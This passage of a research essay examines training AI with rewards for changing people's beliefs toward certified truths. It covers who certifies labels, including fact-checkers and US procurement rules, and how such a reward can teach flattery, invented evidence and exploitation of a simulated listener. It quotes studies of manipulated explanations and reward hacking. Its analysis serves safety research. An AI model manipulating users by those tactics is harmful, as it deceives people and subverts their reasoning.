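Certifiers also decide which questions get a label. The 2023 data set in *Is Fact-Checking Politically Neutral?* contained 35,014 statements that PolitiFact and Snopes had checked over 15 years. That is about 2% of the number of requests that Grok and Perplexity received in eight months. Fact-checkers disagree about what deserves checking. *Checkworthiness in Automatic Claim Detection Models* (2020) describes a collection of sentences from US presidential debates in which only one of 880 appeared on all nine sources' lists.

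Most of the verdicts fact-checkers publish are negative. Wack and Warren cite figures showing that only 11% of PolitiFact's articles and 29% of Snopes' gave a verdict of "true" or "mostly true". Community Notes are even more one-sided. Contributors can write a note confirming that a post is accurate, but X never displays such notes. Yet when Grok gave a clear verdict on a post that someone had questioned, it judged the post true 51.4% of the time.

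This imbalance would distort a truth-directed reward even if every label were correct. If a developer used PolitiFact's verdicts and counted half-true claims as false, increasing people's doubt would earn a reward on about 89% of the training questions. A policy could then do well by learning to argue against almost everything. If Grok's verdicts are right, the same policy would mislead people about half the posts they ask about. A review of 67 experimental articles, which Wack and Warren cite, found that people are already worse at recognising true news than false news, so the added doubt would do harm.

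A developer can reduce this problem by balancing true and false claims in the training set. Some labels for true claims already exist. In Wack and Warren's sample, contributors wrote 2,981 notes confirming posts, and X publishes these notes in its data even though it doesn't display them.

### Comparing the candidates

Agreement is only one consideration in choosing a certifier. The others below are judgments about each institution's incentives and procedures, not measurements.

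| Certifier | Accuracy | Speed | Independence | Openness to correction | Who might capture it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Hard for outsiders to measure | Immediate | Low, since it sells the system | Can change labels quickly, but usually in private | Owners, investors and large customers |
| Professional fact-checkers | High agreement on claims they choose, much lower on users' posts | Often days | Fairly high, depending on funding | Published reasoning that others can challenge | Funders, or a shared political outlook |
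| Scientific bodies | Strong on settled questions, weaker on new ones | Months to decades | High where funding and appointments are independent | Follows new evidence, often slowly | Industry, governments or a dominant school of thought |
| Cross-camp crowds | 80.2% match between note writers and cited fact-checks | Often no verdict at all | High among raters, but the platform sets the rules | Anyone eligible can write or rate a note | Organised groups of raters, or the platform's owner |
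| Governments | Varies by agency and subject | Fast by decree, slow by formal procedure | Low on questions about their own conduct | Courts, elections and public comment | The party in power |
| AI fact-checkers | Grok matches a professional 57.9% of the time | Seconds | Depends on the developer | Easy to rerun, but reasoning may be unclear | Whoever configures the system or selects its sources |

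Scientific bodies are probably the best judges of questions that a field has studied for years, but their authority can make early mistakes harmful. In March 2020, the World Health Organization told the public that COVID-19 was not airborne, and in 2021 it acknowledged that the virus spreads through the air. If a developer had used the early statement as a training label, the system would have learned to argue people out of a correct belief that affected their safety.

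Only AI fact-checkers are fast enough to label whatever users ask about, so developers are likely to rely on them. But their verdicts can be hard to challenge. In Wack and Warren's sample, only 30.4% of Grok's answers named or linked to a source. Another 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and 9.8% gave a verdict without evidence. If the developer also makes the AI fact-checker, it is no more independent than the developer.

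### Adjudicating truth

In *Truthful AI*, Evans and colleagues explain how an institution could judge what AI systems say. They would prohibit *negligent falsehoods*, which are statements that AI systems of the time should have recognised as unacceptably likely to be false. A judge would first decide whether a statement was probably false, using all the evidence, including anything discovered later, and then whether a comparable system could have known this. Suppose a sales chatbot claims that a hat blocks almost all ultraviolet light, when it blocks only one kind. The claim would be negligent if nearly all similar systems would have answered more truthfully.

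One body would certify systems before release, and another would rule on complaints afterwards. Cheap software could screen suspicious statements, leaving the hardest cases to expert panels or to juries with time to study the subject. Developers could present evidence for a disputed statement. The judges would explain important rulings publicly and treat many as provisional. They could reverse a penalty if the statement turned out to be true.

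Evans and colleagues also describe how such an institution could go wrong. *Capture* occurs when political or commercial interests gain control of its verdicts. For example, a government might appoint sympathetic judges in a politicised field. *Ossification* occurs when verdicts stop responding to evidence. Capture can lead to ossification if later judges follow the biased rulings as precedents, or use AI systems that earlier judges approved.

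Training on people's beliefs could make ossification worse. A model retains the effects of its labels, and its arguments may influence the people and publications that a certifier later consults. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, by Marchal, Chan and colleagues at Google (2026), cites an estimate that AI writes all or part of about 9% of US news articles. A certifier that counts how many sources support a claim could therefore be counting sources that repeat its own earlier verdicts.

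To limit these risks, Evans and colleagues would target only egregious untruths. On questions where informed people reasonably disagree, a system could say almost anything if it expressed suitable doubt. It could even say that the Earth seems flat to it, if it added that nearly every scientist disagrees. Judges could penalise an unqualified claim that high minimum wages don't reduce employment, but allow a cautious version that mentions the disagreement.

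This works for a standard because judges don't have to rule on most statements, but a truth-directed reward requires a recorded answer for every training question. Suppose the recorded answer is that minimum wages don't substantially reduce employment, and a listener gives that answer a probability of 50%. A one-sided argument that raises this to 90% earns +0.40, while a cautious argument that raises it to 65% earns +0.15. The one-sided argument, which Evans and colleagues would penalise, gets the higher reward, so training would discourage the caveats they rely on to protect dissent.

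A developer could stay closer to the proposal by training only on questions whose answers have overwhelming evidence. Those questions would still cover many widely believed falsehoods, such as false claims about vaccines. Alternatively, the certifier could record a probability, such as 60%, and the developer could penalise the squared difference between that probability and the listener's final confidence. Someone would still have to choose the 60%, but an error of ten points would do much less harm than labelling a disputed answer as certain.

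Neither change solves another problem that Evans and colleagues identify. If a system understands a subject better than its judges, the judges must either penalise claims they can't check, which loses useful knowledge, or accept them, which lets the system mislead people. In 2021, Evans and colleagues could say that groups of human experts still outperformed AI on almost every question. Designers of a certifier can no longer safely assume this.

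### The US government as a buyer of truthful AI

The US government has taken on part of the certifier's role through its purchasing rules. President Trump's July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, sets two principles for the language models that federal agencies buy. The models must be *truth-seeking*, which means answering factual questions truthfully, prioritising historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledging uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. They must also be *ideologically neutral*, which means not manipulating answers in favour of "ideological dogmas". *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that the order gives DEI (diversity, equity and inclusion) as an example of such a dogma.

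The Office of Management and Budget gave agencies their instructions in December 2025 in a memo, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). The memo repeats both principles but drops the reference to DEI. It doesn't list correct answers or name a body to settle factual disputes. Agencies must collect documents from the vendor, such as a summary of the model's training and test scores, and give users a way to report violations. They can end a contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. Hickok (2026) criticises the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

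Agencies have turned the principles into different contract terms. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter to its contracting officers, contains one of the stricter versions. Vendors must use processes reasonably designed to promote accuracy and must correct repeated errors at their own expense. If a vendor doesn't fix a serious violation in time, the department can withhold payment.

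The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for much of the government, softened its terms. Technology companies including Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia had objected to an earlier draft (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the final version mostly drops the phrase "unbiased AI principles" and requires only "reasonable efforts" to make models answer factually. But the government may run automated tests for bias, truthfulness and any other factors it chooses, and may suspend a model's use at any time. Vendors have seven days to report a change that makes a model materially less truthful.

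The GSA's clause took effect on October 19, 2026. It is policy for now, but the law firm Wiley expects formal rulemaking to follow (*GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, 2026). On October 20, the Pentagon issued contract templates for both principles and, in an accompanying memo, called compliance with the White House directives mandatory. The budget office's memo expires in December 2027 unless the office's director extends it.

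None of these rules specifies what developers should reward in training. They influence training indirectly, because a company that wants federal contracts has a reason to train its models to pass the government's tests. If the company sells the same model to everyone, the test writers' idea of truthfulness could also affect what the public hears. The danger of capture depends heavily on how the government designs the tests. Published questions with cited evidence would let outsiders spot a political answer, but the GSA's open-ended right to assess "other factors" gives them no such check.

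The uncertainty requirement is a useful safeguard because it would count against a system that pushed people to certainty on a disputed question. But a model could meet the requirement in its wording and still leave people too sure. Agencies mostly examine what a model says, whereas a truth-directed reward depends on what people end up believing.

Marchal and colleagues, of Google DeepMind and Google Research, argue that people should trust an AI system as a source of knowledge only if it is demonstrably competent, behaves in intellectually responsible ways and makes claims that others can test. They also propose technical records of where information came from. Such records would make a developer's verdicts easier to challenge, but the paper is a research proposal, not a commitment by Google.

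### Is any certifier safe?

Some objections apply even if the certifier is honest and competent. The more people its verdicts can persuade, the more there is to gain from controlling it, so a reliable certifier will attract people who try. Its errors may also become harder to correct, because the people most likely to discover them are those who doubt its verdicts, and the system has learned to talk them out of their doubts. On this view, developers should not use people's beliefs as a training signal at all, whoever supplies the labels.

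Defenders of certification reply that every trained model already reflects someone's judgments about what is true. Developers choose its training texts and decide which answers to reward, usually without publishing the details. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (Loi, 2026) argues that models therefore follow hidden policies about what to believe and whom to trust. In one test, GPT-6 Sol rated the strength of a national-security argument at 0.36 out of 1 when it was attributed to CODEPINK, an anti-war group, and at 0.64 when it was attributed to the College Republicans. For a civil-rights argument, the two ratings were 0.74 and 0.72. In different conversations, Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes recommended judging an argument regardless of its source, but once stressed the source's importance.

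Loi's results support the claim that models contain unstated policies, and Loi argues for making them explicit. The results don't show that developers should give those policies more power. A model that only answers questions may repeat a mistaken verdict, but a truth-directed reward trains a model to find the most effective way of convincing people of it. Developers can also publish the principles behind their models without rewarding changes in belief. So only a developer that has decided to use such a reward has to choose between open and hidden certification.

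Developers that do can use Loi's distinction between two kinds of rules. A *Platonic* approach relies on a central authority to certify correct reasoning, while a *Liberal* one sets fair procedures for challenging claims. Loi accepts the Platonic approach where people can inspect a claim directly, as with a mathematical proof, but prefers the Liberal one where they have to rely on testimony. Most questions about history, politics and current events depend on testimony.

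Using several certifiers would make the labels harder to control, as Evans and colleagues suggest, though it also gives outside interests more targets. The result depends on how the developer combines the verdicts. Suppose there are three certifiers and each has an independent 10% chance of capture. The chance that at least one falls is 27.1%:

> 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271

If each of three certifiers has an independent 10% chance of being captured by outside interests, and any one of them can add a label, there is about a 27% chance that those interests can add a false one. That chance falls to 2.8% if two certifiers must agree and 0.1% if all three must. But under a unanimous rule, a single captured certifier can block a true label. Independence matters more than the number of certifiers, since a government or owner with influence over all three could defeat any of these rules.

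X shows a Community Note only when raters reach a kind of plural agreement. A developer could similarly leave a claim out of training when certifiers disagree. This is sensible when the evidence is mixed, but risky when the dispute is only political. Evans and colleagues give the example of evolution and intelligent design, where powerful interests may contest a question even though the evidence is clear. If controversy alone were enough to exclude a claim, any organised group could keep a well-established fact out of training by disputing it. The decision to leave a claim out should therefore depend on the state of the evidence, which someone still has to judge.

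Publishing the labels, with the evidence and the certifier's name, would let outsiders look for errors and political patterns. They could also check whether a supposedly balanced training set mostly rewards doubt. A developer could keep a separate set of test questions private so that publishing the labels didn't make testing useless.

A successful appeal would need to change the trained model as well as the published record. The developer would have to record which labels it used to train each version, tell users about important reversals, and retrain the model or block it from arguing for the old answer. Evans and colleagues would also have judges re-examine rulings without waiting for a complaint. This is especially useful for a persuasive system, because people it has convinced of a wrong answer have little reason to appeal.

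## How a reward for true beliefs can teach manipulation

Even a developer with an honest certifier and flawless labels could end up training a system to manipulate people, because an outcome-only reward depends on a person's final belief, not on how they reached it. Two messages that leave someone equally confident in the true answer earn the same reward, even if one gives a good reason and the other exploits a weakness.

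### Two messages with the same reward

An AI could try to persuade the person who gives a 30% chance to Venus being hotter than Mercury by explaining how Venus's thick atmosphere traps heat. It could also flatter them by saying that they are clearly a sharp thinker, and that sharp thinkers don't fall for the lazy idea that the planet nearer the Sun must be hotter. If either message would raise their confidence to 60%, both would earn +0.30, although only the explanation teaches them why the answer is right.

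With the rewards tied, the outcome depends on what the untrained model tends to write. Suppose it explains the atmosphere 5% of the time, flatters 20% of the time, and otherwise writes something that changes nobody's mind. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, each kind of message has an adjustable score, and a higher score makes the message more likely. On average, each round of training changes the scores like this:

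> change in score is proportional to probability of the message × (its reward − average reward)

The average reward is 0.25 × 0.30 = 0.075, so the explanation and the flattery both beat it by 0.225. But the policy produces flattery four times as often, so training raises its score four times as fast. Following the equation until useless messages have almost disappeared gives this result:

| Kind of message | Before training | After training |
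|---|---|---|
| Explains the atmosphere | 5% | 2% |
| Flatters the listener | 20% | 97% |
| Changes nobody's mind | 75% | 1% |

The explanation has become rarer even though it always received as much reward as the flattery. Real language models are more complicated, because training them on one message also changes how likely they are to write others. But *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning in language models, derives a related equation and concludes that training can make a model abandon correct but less general strategies in favour of easier ones.

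The smaller terms in a reward can also break the tie, regardless of whether the reasons are good. Under HD-RL's length penalty, a compliment that is 40 tokens shorter than an explanation scores 0.04 higher. The penalty for departing from the original model favors that model's existing habits, good or bad.

Flattery could become more common even if it persuaded no one. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained a very simple policy with the same method as HD-RL. The reward depended only on the quality of the policy's actions, not on another trait they had. That trait became more common when it was positively correlated with quality and less common when it was negatively correlated. So if a policy's clearest explanations were also its most flattering, training on belief would make its explanations both clearer and more flattering.

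When Costello and colleagues had GPT-4o argue against conspiracy theories, 11.8% of its claims were false in the version without safeguards, 4.5% in the standard version and 4.0% when they told it to be accurate. All three versions lowered belief by similar amounts, so a reward for moving people toward true beliefs would have scored the version with the most false claims about as highly as the other two.

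### Flattery or evidence?

It matters little that the reward doesn't distinguish good reasons from manipulation if good reasons move people most, or if a model finds them most easily. The evidence is mixed. Flattery had the strongest association with success in Jones and colleagues' conversations about factual questions, though they didn't assign it at random. Research on conspiracy theories points toward good reasons instead.

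*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) found that talking with GPT-4 Turbo reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20%, and the effect remained two months later. Several features of the conversations might have caused this, such as the evidence, the effort to persuade or the fact that the speaker was an AI. *Just the Facts* reports an experiment designed to separate these features, with 1,297 people and eight versions of the conversation. In one version the researchers told people that the AI aimed to change their minds, in another they asked people to debate it, and in another the AI kept its explanations short. None of these changes removed the effect.

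Belief still fell when the AI supplied facts without otherwise trying to persuade, but the effect disappeared when it tried to persuade without presenting any counterevidence. The researchers also classified the AI's tactics and found that only those based on reasoning significantly accounted for the change in belief. People who felt persuaded mostly credited the AI's rational, evidence-focused approach. The effect was also larger among people who scored higher on *actively open-minded thinking*, a willingness to look for and weigh evidence against one's own views. One would expect the reverse if the AI had relied on tricks that work best on people who don't think things through.

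The speaker's identity doesn't seem to explain the effect either. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* describes a related experiment with 955 people, in which the conversations worked even when people thought the AI was human.

This is good evidence that facts were what persuaded people in these conversations, and training a policy on such people would reward it for supplying facts. It is weaker evidence about what else training might find, because the experimenters told GPT-4 how to argue but nobody trained it on how its messages affected people. If a model fails to persuade without evidence, that shows only that its own attempts don't work, whereas reinforcement learning can try thousands of alternatives and keep the few that succeed. Flattery could also make evidence more persuasive even if it can't replace it, and training would then favour messages that contain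 both.

The evidence also doesn't have to be real to persuade. Costello and colleagues call persuasion by facts "truth-blind" for the listener, who can't check claims during a conversation.

### The verdict in HD-RL's hints

HD-RL's hints are not allowed to state a verdict, but Shu and colleagues acknowledge that the wording can still imply one. They give the example of an AI-written post whose supposed author feels "pumped but pretty nervous too" about a new job. A hint pointing to those words suggests a machine wrote them if it calls them a neatly balanced emotional contrast, but a person if it calls them informal, emotive language.

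The trained policy seems to have picked up this vocabulary. For their analysis of the original hints, the researchers listed words that suggest AI authorship, including "balanced", "calibrated", "smooth" and "structured", and words that suggest a human, including "grammatical", "awkward" and "imperfection". In the examples they print, the trained policy's hints point to "carefully balanced disclaimers", "emotionally calibrated appeals" and "structured self-disclosure" in two AI-written posts, and to "grammatical awkwardness" and "imperfect wording" in two human posts. Someone who read only these descriptions could probably guess all four correctly. The other policies' hints for the AI-written posts mostly mention features that suggest a human, such as emotional vulnerability and informal idioms. Four posts chosen by the researchers can't show how common the pattern is, but it is what one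 would expect from a reward that depends only on the reader's answer.

This isn't necessarily manipulation. Neat balance may be a sign of AI writing, and it can be sensible to follow the suggestion of a system that is usually right. But a reader who checks the post and finds the pattern has a reason for the answer, while one who only reacts to the word "calibrated" has adopted the system's opinion without being told it was an opinion. The results of HD-RL's final test are consistent with either kind of reader.

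An experiment could test whether readers are picking up a verdict or judging the evidence by giving them different hints about the same phrase. For each post, some readers would get a hint that suggests AI wrote it, some a hint that suggests a human did, and some a neutral hint, such as "Look at the phrase 'pumped but pretty nervous too'". If readers' answers follow the hint regardless of who wrote the post, they are picking up a verdict. If the neutral hint produces most of the improvement, they are judging the evidence. Showing another group the hints without the post would show how much of the answer the hints contain.

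A cheaper test would be to retrain the human decision simulator without the posts, as Shu and colleagues have already done without the hints. If it then predicted readers' choices nearly as well as before, the readers were probably paying more attention to the hints than to the posts they were supposed to be examining.

Taking the hints away afterwards would also help. In HD-RL's final test, readers improved by about four percentage points over 20 posts. But the hints were always on screen, so readers may have become better at recognising AI writing or just better at interpreting the hints. They would do better on new posts without hints only if they had become better at recognising AI writing.

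### Explanations built to produce a decision

An earlier experiment shows that an explanation can improve people's decisions even when it explains little or nothing. Li and Yin (2024), in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, gave people four tasks: guessing whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend, whether a text was biased and whether it was toxic. An AI recommended an answer and showed how much each feature, such as education or age, had supposedly contributed to it.

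The researchers first fitted small neural networks to the decisions of 272 people. These behaviour models predicted 65% to 79% of decisions correctly, depending on the task. For each case, the researchers chose the decision they wanted people to make, then adjusted random contribution scores until the behaviour model predicted that decision. The scores had to support the AI's recommendation overall but could otherwise take any values. Since the procedure did not use the AI model itself, the resulting explanation contained no information about how the AI had reached its recommendation.

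In one version the goal was discrimination, so the targets were "high income" for men and "low income" for women, and "will reoffend" for Black defendants and "won't reoffend" for white ones. The altered explanations made people's decisions significantly less fair than genuine explanations did on at least one measure in three of the four tasks. In the other version the goal was accuracy, and each target was the answer favoured by a statistical combination of the AI's recommendation and people's independent judgments. This combination was generally more accurate than either alone. People's accuracy rose significantly in three tasks but didn't rise in toxicity detection, where they were already right more than 80% of the time.

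In both versions, people rated the altered explanations about as transparent, useful and trustworthy as the genuine ones. The ratings gave no sign that anyone noticed something odd, though they are a crude way to check. They also cast some doubt on the self-reports in *Just the Facts*, since people may sincerely credit an explanation for reasons that have little to do with how it affected them.

Shu and colleagues criticise this approach for steering people to a target response instead of helping them understand the task. The criticism is fair, but HD-RL's reward doesn't measure understanding either. The two methods differ mainly in format. HD-RL's hints have to describe something the reader can look for in the post, whereas Li and Yin's scores described the inner workings of a model that nobody could inspect. That restriction protects readers from manipulation, not the choice of true answers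 as the target.

### Exploiting the simulator

A policy trained against a simulator can also learn messages that work only on the simulator. Suppose HD-RL's policy writes eight sets of hints for a post, and each would actually lead 60% of readers to the right answer. Suppose also that the simulator's predictions have random errors of typically five percentage points. On average, the highest of the eight predictions will then be about 67%. Training will favour that set over the others, although it scored higher only because of the simulator's errors.

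HD-RL's method of comparison makes this worse when the real differences are small. Because the training program divides by the group's standard deviation, a set that appears better only because of small errors can be reinforced as strongly as one that is much better than the others. Random errors will largely cancel out over many posts, but systematic ones won't. For example, if the simulator overrates hints that quote the post, the policy will learn to quote more, whether or not quoting helps anyone.

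An experiment with a different system shows the risk of relying too heavily on a simulated listener's beliefs. In *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to persuade a larger one, which played people who resisted a proposal in various ways. After each reply, the program asked the listener three yes-or-no questions, such as whether it was becoming more open to the proposal, and read the answers from the listener model's internal probabilities. The reward combined the listener's final decision, a judge's score for strategy and the change in these beliefs.

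| Weight on measured beliefs | Listeners who fully accepted the proposal |
|---|---|
| 0 | 35.8% |
| 0.5 | 52.5% |
| 1 | 30.0% |

Giving beliefs some weight in the reward helped, because it gave the policy feedback during the conversation. With too much weight, the policy raised the measured beliefs as much as the best version did but won far fewer acceptances. It had learned to make the listener report openness without leading the listener to a decision. Each weight had only one training run, and the goal was to win acceptance, not to convey a truth. Still, the belief measure failed to track acceptances even though both came from the same simulated listener. Liu and colleagues note that such a reward can be only as faithful as the simulation behind it.

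Developers can check for this by comparing the simulator's predictions with people's behaviour. If the simulator predicted that 75% of readers would choose correctly after seeing the trained policy's hints, but only 64% did, its prediction would be 11 points too high. Developers could then correct the simulator using new human decisions collected during training.

Correcting the simulator makes the trained system more effective, but it doesn't make its methods more honest. An accurate simulator no longer rewards messages that don't work on people, but it rewards whatever does work, including flattery if people are susceptible to it.

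### Trying the same technique on false answers

A developer can test what kind of influence a system has learned by having it argue for false answers with the same technique it uses for true ones. Researchers would randomly assign people to hear the technique used for the true answer or for a false one, then compare the average belief shifts. This comparison measures the truth advantage of one technique instead of a whole system. If flattery moves people 0.30 toward the true answer and 0.30 toward a false one, its effect doesn't depend on whether the answer is true.

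Scott Alexander made a similar distinction in *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons* (2017), an essay on the blog Slate Star Codex. He calls logical debate an *asymmetric weapon* because, under good conditions, it is stronger in the hands of those who are right. Violence, rhetoric and moving documentaries are symmetric because either side can use them equally well. For example, a health institute can film a smoker with lung cancer, but a tobacco company can also film someone whose cancer came from asbestos. Those who rely on symmetric weapons can at best "win by coincidence". A persuasive AI that relies on them moves people toward the truth only when the label used to reward it happens to be right.

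Manipulation makes wrong labels harder to find. When a system persuades with good reasons, some listeners will see the flaw in its case for a mislabeled answer, and the unusually small shift in belief may alert the developer. Flattery will get people to accept a wrong answer as readily as a right one, so the developer won't see a smaller shift.

The distinction also affects which technique earns more. Suppose a policy doesn't have the label and works out the right answer with probability a. A technique's average reward is then:

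> a × (shift when the policy is right) − (1 − a) × (shift when it is wrong)

Suppose an explanation moves people by 0.30 when the policy is right but by only 0.10 when it is wrong, because some listeners notice the mistake, while flattery moves them by 0.30 in both cases.

| How often the policy is right | Explanation | Flattery |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.220 | 0.180 |
| 99% | 0.296 | 0.294 |
| 100%, or the label is in the prompt | 0.300 | 0.300 |

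A policy that sometimes makes mistakes therefore has an incentive to give reasons people can check, because people can then resist its false claims, which limits the damage. This incentive weakens as the policy becomes more accurate. On questions that an advanced system nearly always gets right, a reward for true beliefs does little to favour explanation over flattery.

Existing experiments come close to this test. Costello and colleagues found that the truth had a clear advantage only when they told the model to be accurate. So arguing from accurate claims seems to favor the truth more than arguing from whatever claims persuade people.

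In Jones and colleagues' third experiment, true answers won no more agreement than false ones when they were simply stated, but they did when they were argued for in conversation. Among people who got no feedback, GPT-4.5 won agreement in the first four conversations 81% of the time when arguing for true answers and 48% when arguing for false ones. This fits the idea that discussion exposes weak arguments, though the gap was small in the first conversation and grew over the next three. Li and Yin also used one technique for good and bad ends, but they measured accuracy in one case and fairness in the other, so the two effect sizes can't be compared.

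The test has several blind spots. The most important is that a message can combine techniques. Suppose evidence alone moves people 0.20 toward a true answer and 0.05 toward a false one, and flattery adds 0.10 in either direction:

| Message | Shift toward true answer | Shift toward false answer | Truth advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence alone | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Evidence with flattery | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

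The combined message has as large a truth advantage as the evidence alone, but a third of its effect on people who hear the truth comes from flattery. To detect this, researchers would have to test versions with and without the flattery, for both true and false answers.

It is also hard to keep the technique the same when the answer changes from true to false. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against conspiracy theories when told to promote them. In a simple comparison, its technique would appear to work far better for truths than for falsehoods, but that gap would come from the model's refusal to use the technique for falsehoods. Human persuaders pose a similar problem. On the last question in Jones and colleagues' fourth experiment, advisers who had to argue against their own first answer succeeded 74% of the time for true answers and 26% for false ones. For advisers defending their own first answer,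 the rates were 56% and 43%.

Persuading people equally well of true and false claims also doesn't prove that a technique is manipulative. A physicist and a skilled crank may be equally convincing to someone who knows no physics, even though the physicist gives real reasons. The result depends on what listeners can check, so the same technique may work better for true claims among people who know the subject.

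A technique can also work better for falsehoods. LessWrong's *Asymmetric Weapons* defines an asymmetric weapon as one that is inherently more powerful for one side, which needn't be the side that is right. Fabrication may help a falsehood more, since the truth already has real evidence. And a technique that favours the truth can still exploit a weakness. Suppose a system shames people into agreeing by telling them that almost every expert would laugh at their view. If people can often tell when this is a bluff, the threat will work better for true answers, where experts usually do agree. It would pass the test, but people would still be changing their minds out of fear of ridicule.

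## Whether it is wrong to manipulate people toward the truth

A system that flatters or frightens people into a correct answer still gives them a more accurate belief. Whether that excuses the method depends on what manipulation is and what makes it wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) treats these as separate questions, because someone can agree that a message is manipulative and still think it was right to send it.

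### One true belief, six ways to produce it

Suppose a doctor's practice offers its patients a chatbot that answers questions about vaccines. One patient, an adult who never had the measles vaccine, gives a probability of 40% to the claim that the vaccine is far safer than measles. The claim is true. About one in 1,000 people who catch measles develop inflammation of the brain, while the vaccine causes a severe allergic reaction in roughly one dose per million. Suppose also that the chatbot could raise her confidence to 80% in any of six ways:

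| Means | What the chatbot does |
|---|---|
| Plain evidence | Gives both figures, explains where they come from and mentions the common mild side effects |
| Vivid true story | Describes a real unvaccinated patient who spent weeks in hospital with measles and lost his hearing |
| Chosen framing | Says that 999,999 doses in a million cause no severe allergic reaction, not that one dose does |
| Flattery | Tells her that someone as thoughtful as she is will see through the scare stories |
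| Invented consensus | Cites a survey in which 98% of doctors called the vaccine safe, though nobody ran such a survey |
| False evidence | Describes the results of a clinical trial that never took place |

Each of these would earn a truth-directed reward of +0.40, but only the invented survey and the false trial rely on made-up facts about vaccines or doctors.

### What makes an influence manipulative

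Many writers have suggested that manipulation bypasses reason. Taken literally, this description would cover subliminal messages, if they worked as people imagine, but it wouldn't cover any of the six means, because the patient always thinks about what the chatbot tells her. If it covers any influence that isn't rational, it includes far too much, such as dressing well for a job interview or using graphic warnings about smoking.

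Some recent accounts hold that a manipulator subverts reason instead of bypassing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Massimo Renzo's version, in which the manipulator exploits a person's ability to respond to reasons to make them do the wrong thing, or do the right thing for the wrong reason. Renzo is writing about actions, but the second possibility applies equally to beliefs. If flattery leads a patient to believe a vaccine is safe because she wants to be a thoughtful person, she believes something true for a bad reason, since her wish is not evidence that the vaccine is safe.

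Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define manipulation in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* as hidden influence, which people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. Framing is a clear example, because the patient doesn't notice how the sentence's wording affects her. The invented survey and the false trial also count, since she can't see that they are made up. Flattery counts only if she doesn't recognise it.

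Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, objects that some manipulation is open. In one example, a father tells his adult daughter that he and her mother will be sick with fear if she visits New York, and she cancels the trip out of guilt. Klenk also finds it odd that whether someone has manipulated a victim should depend on whether the victim notices. On the hidden-influence view, if the patient saw through the chatbot's compliment, the chatbot would not have manipulated her, even though it had done the same thing. Defenders of the view can reply that someone who recognises a guilt trip and gives in has acted on a bad reason rather than been manipulated. That reply is consistent, but it means that a practice could stop its chatbot's flattery from being manipulative just by warning patients about it.

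Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, starts from norms for mental states. Beliefs should be true, attention should go to what is relevant, and emotions should suit the situation. Manipulating someone means trying to make them fall short of these norms. The patient's final belief about the vaccine meets the first norm because it is true, but the invented survey gives her a false belief along the way. The story is manipulative if it makes her more afraid of measles than the danger warrants, or fixes her attention on one man and away from the figures. If she had thought of measles as a harmless rash, the same story might raise her fear to a suitable level. Noggle applies the persuader's own standards, so someone who sincerely thinks the fear is appropriate isn't manipulating her.

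On Klenk's own account, whether influence is manipulative depends on why the persuader chose the method. A manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel something, and doesn't care whether the method reveals the reasons for it. The test is whether the persuader would have used the same method if it had revealed no reasons. Parents often fail this test, as do officials who design helpful defaults. They may care whether a person has good reasons without caring whether the method shows that person those reasons. Klenk doesn't think this is always wrong, and suspects it is often permissible with young children.

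Under Klenk's test, a doctor doesn't manipulate a patient by giving her plain evidence so that she can see for herself why the vaccine is safe. But when a chatbot is trained with an outcome-only reward, the reward favours plain evidence only because it changes beliefs. By this standard, even an accurate explanation from the chatbot can be manipulative. The fault then lies in how the developer chose to train the system, and removing the worst messages wouldn't correct it.

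Even if a chatbot has no intentions, its use may still involve manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several possible reasons: manipulation may not require intentions, machines may manipulate only in a looser sense, or the manipulation may lie in a developer's failure to take enough care. The last reason is enough here, because people chose the reward and gave the chatbot to patients.

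The truth of the patient's final belief does not affect whether a method subverts reason, hides its influence or disregards reasons. Truth matters more in Noggle's account, but that account applies to every belief the chatbot produces, including the patient's beliefs about the survey and about herself. Anne Barnhill's revision goes further toward excusing helpful manipulation, since it counts a person as manipulated only if they fall short of the norms in a way that is typically, or in the circumstances probably, against their interests. A defender of the flattery could argue that it served the patient's interests, though Barnhill's "typically" leaves room to disagree.

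### Reasons to permit some of it

Few philosophers think manipulation is always wrong. The standard counterexample is an interrogator who manipulates a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is. One way to allow for such cases is to say that manipulation is *pro tanto* wrong, meaning that it always counts against an action but other considerations can outweigh it. Another is to say that it is *prima facie* wrong, meaning that it is presumed wrong but is sometimes not wrong at all, as with a bluff in a card game. The difference matters when a chatbot uses flattery to persuade a patient of something true, though plain evidence would have worked. If manipulation is pro tanto wrong, the chatbot should have used the evidence, even if the flattery did no harm.

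The most obvious reason to permit manipulation is that false beliefs cause harm. An adult who skips the measles vaccine because of a false belief can catch the disease and pass it to a baby too young to be vaccinated. This reason is serious, but it isn't specific to truth, since it would also support spreading a false belief if that got more people vaccinated.

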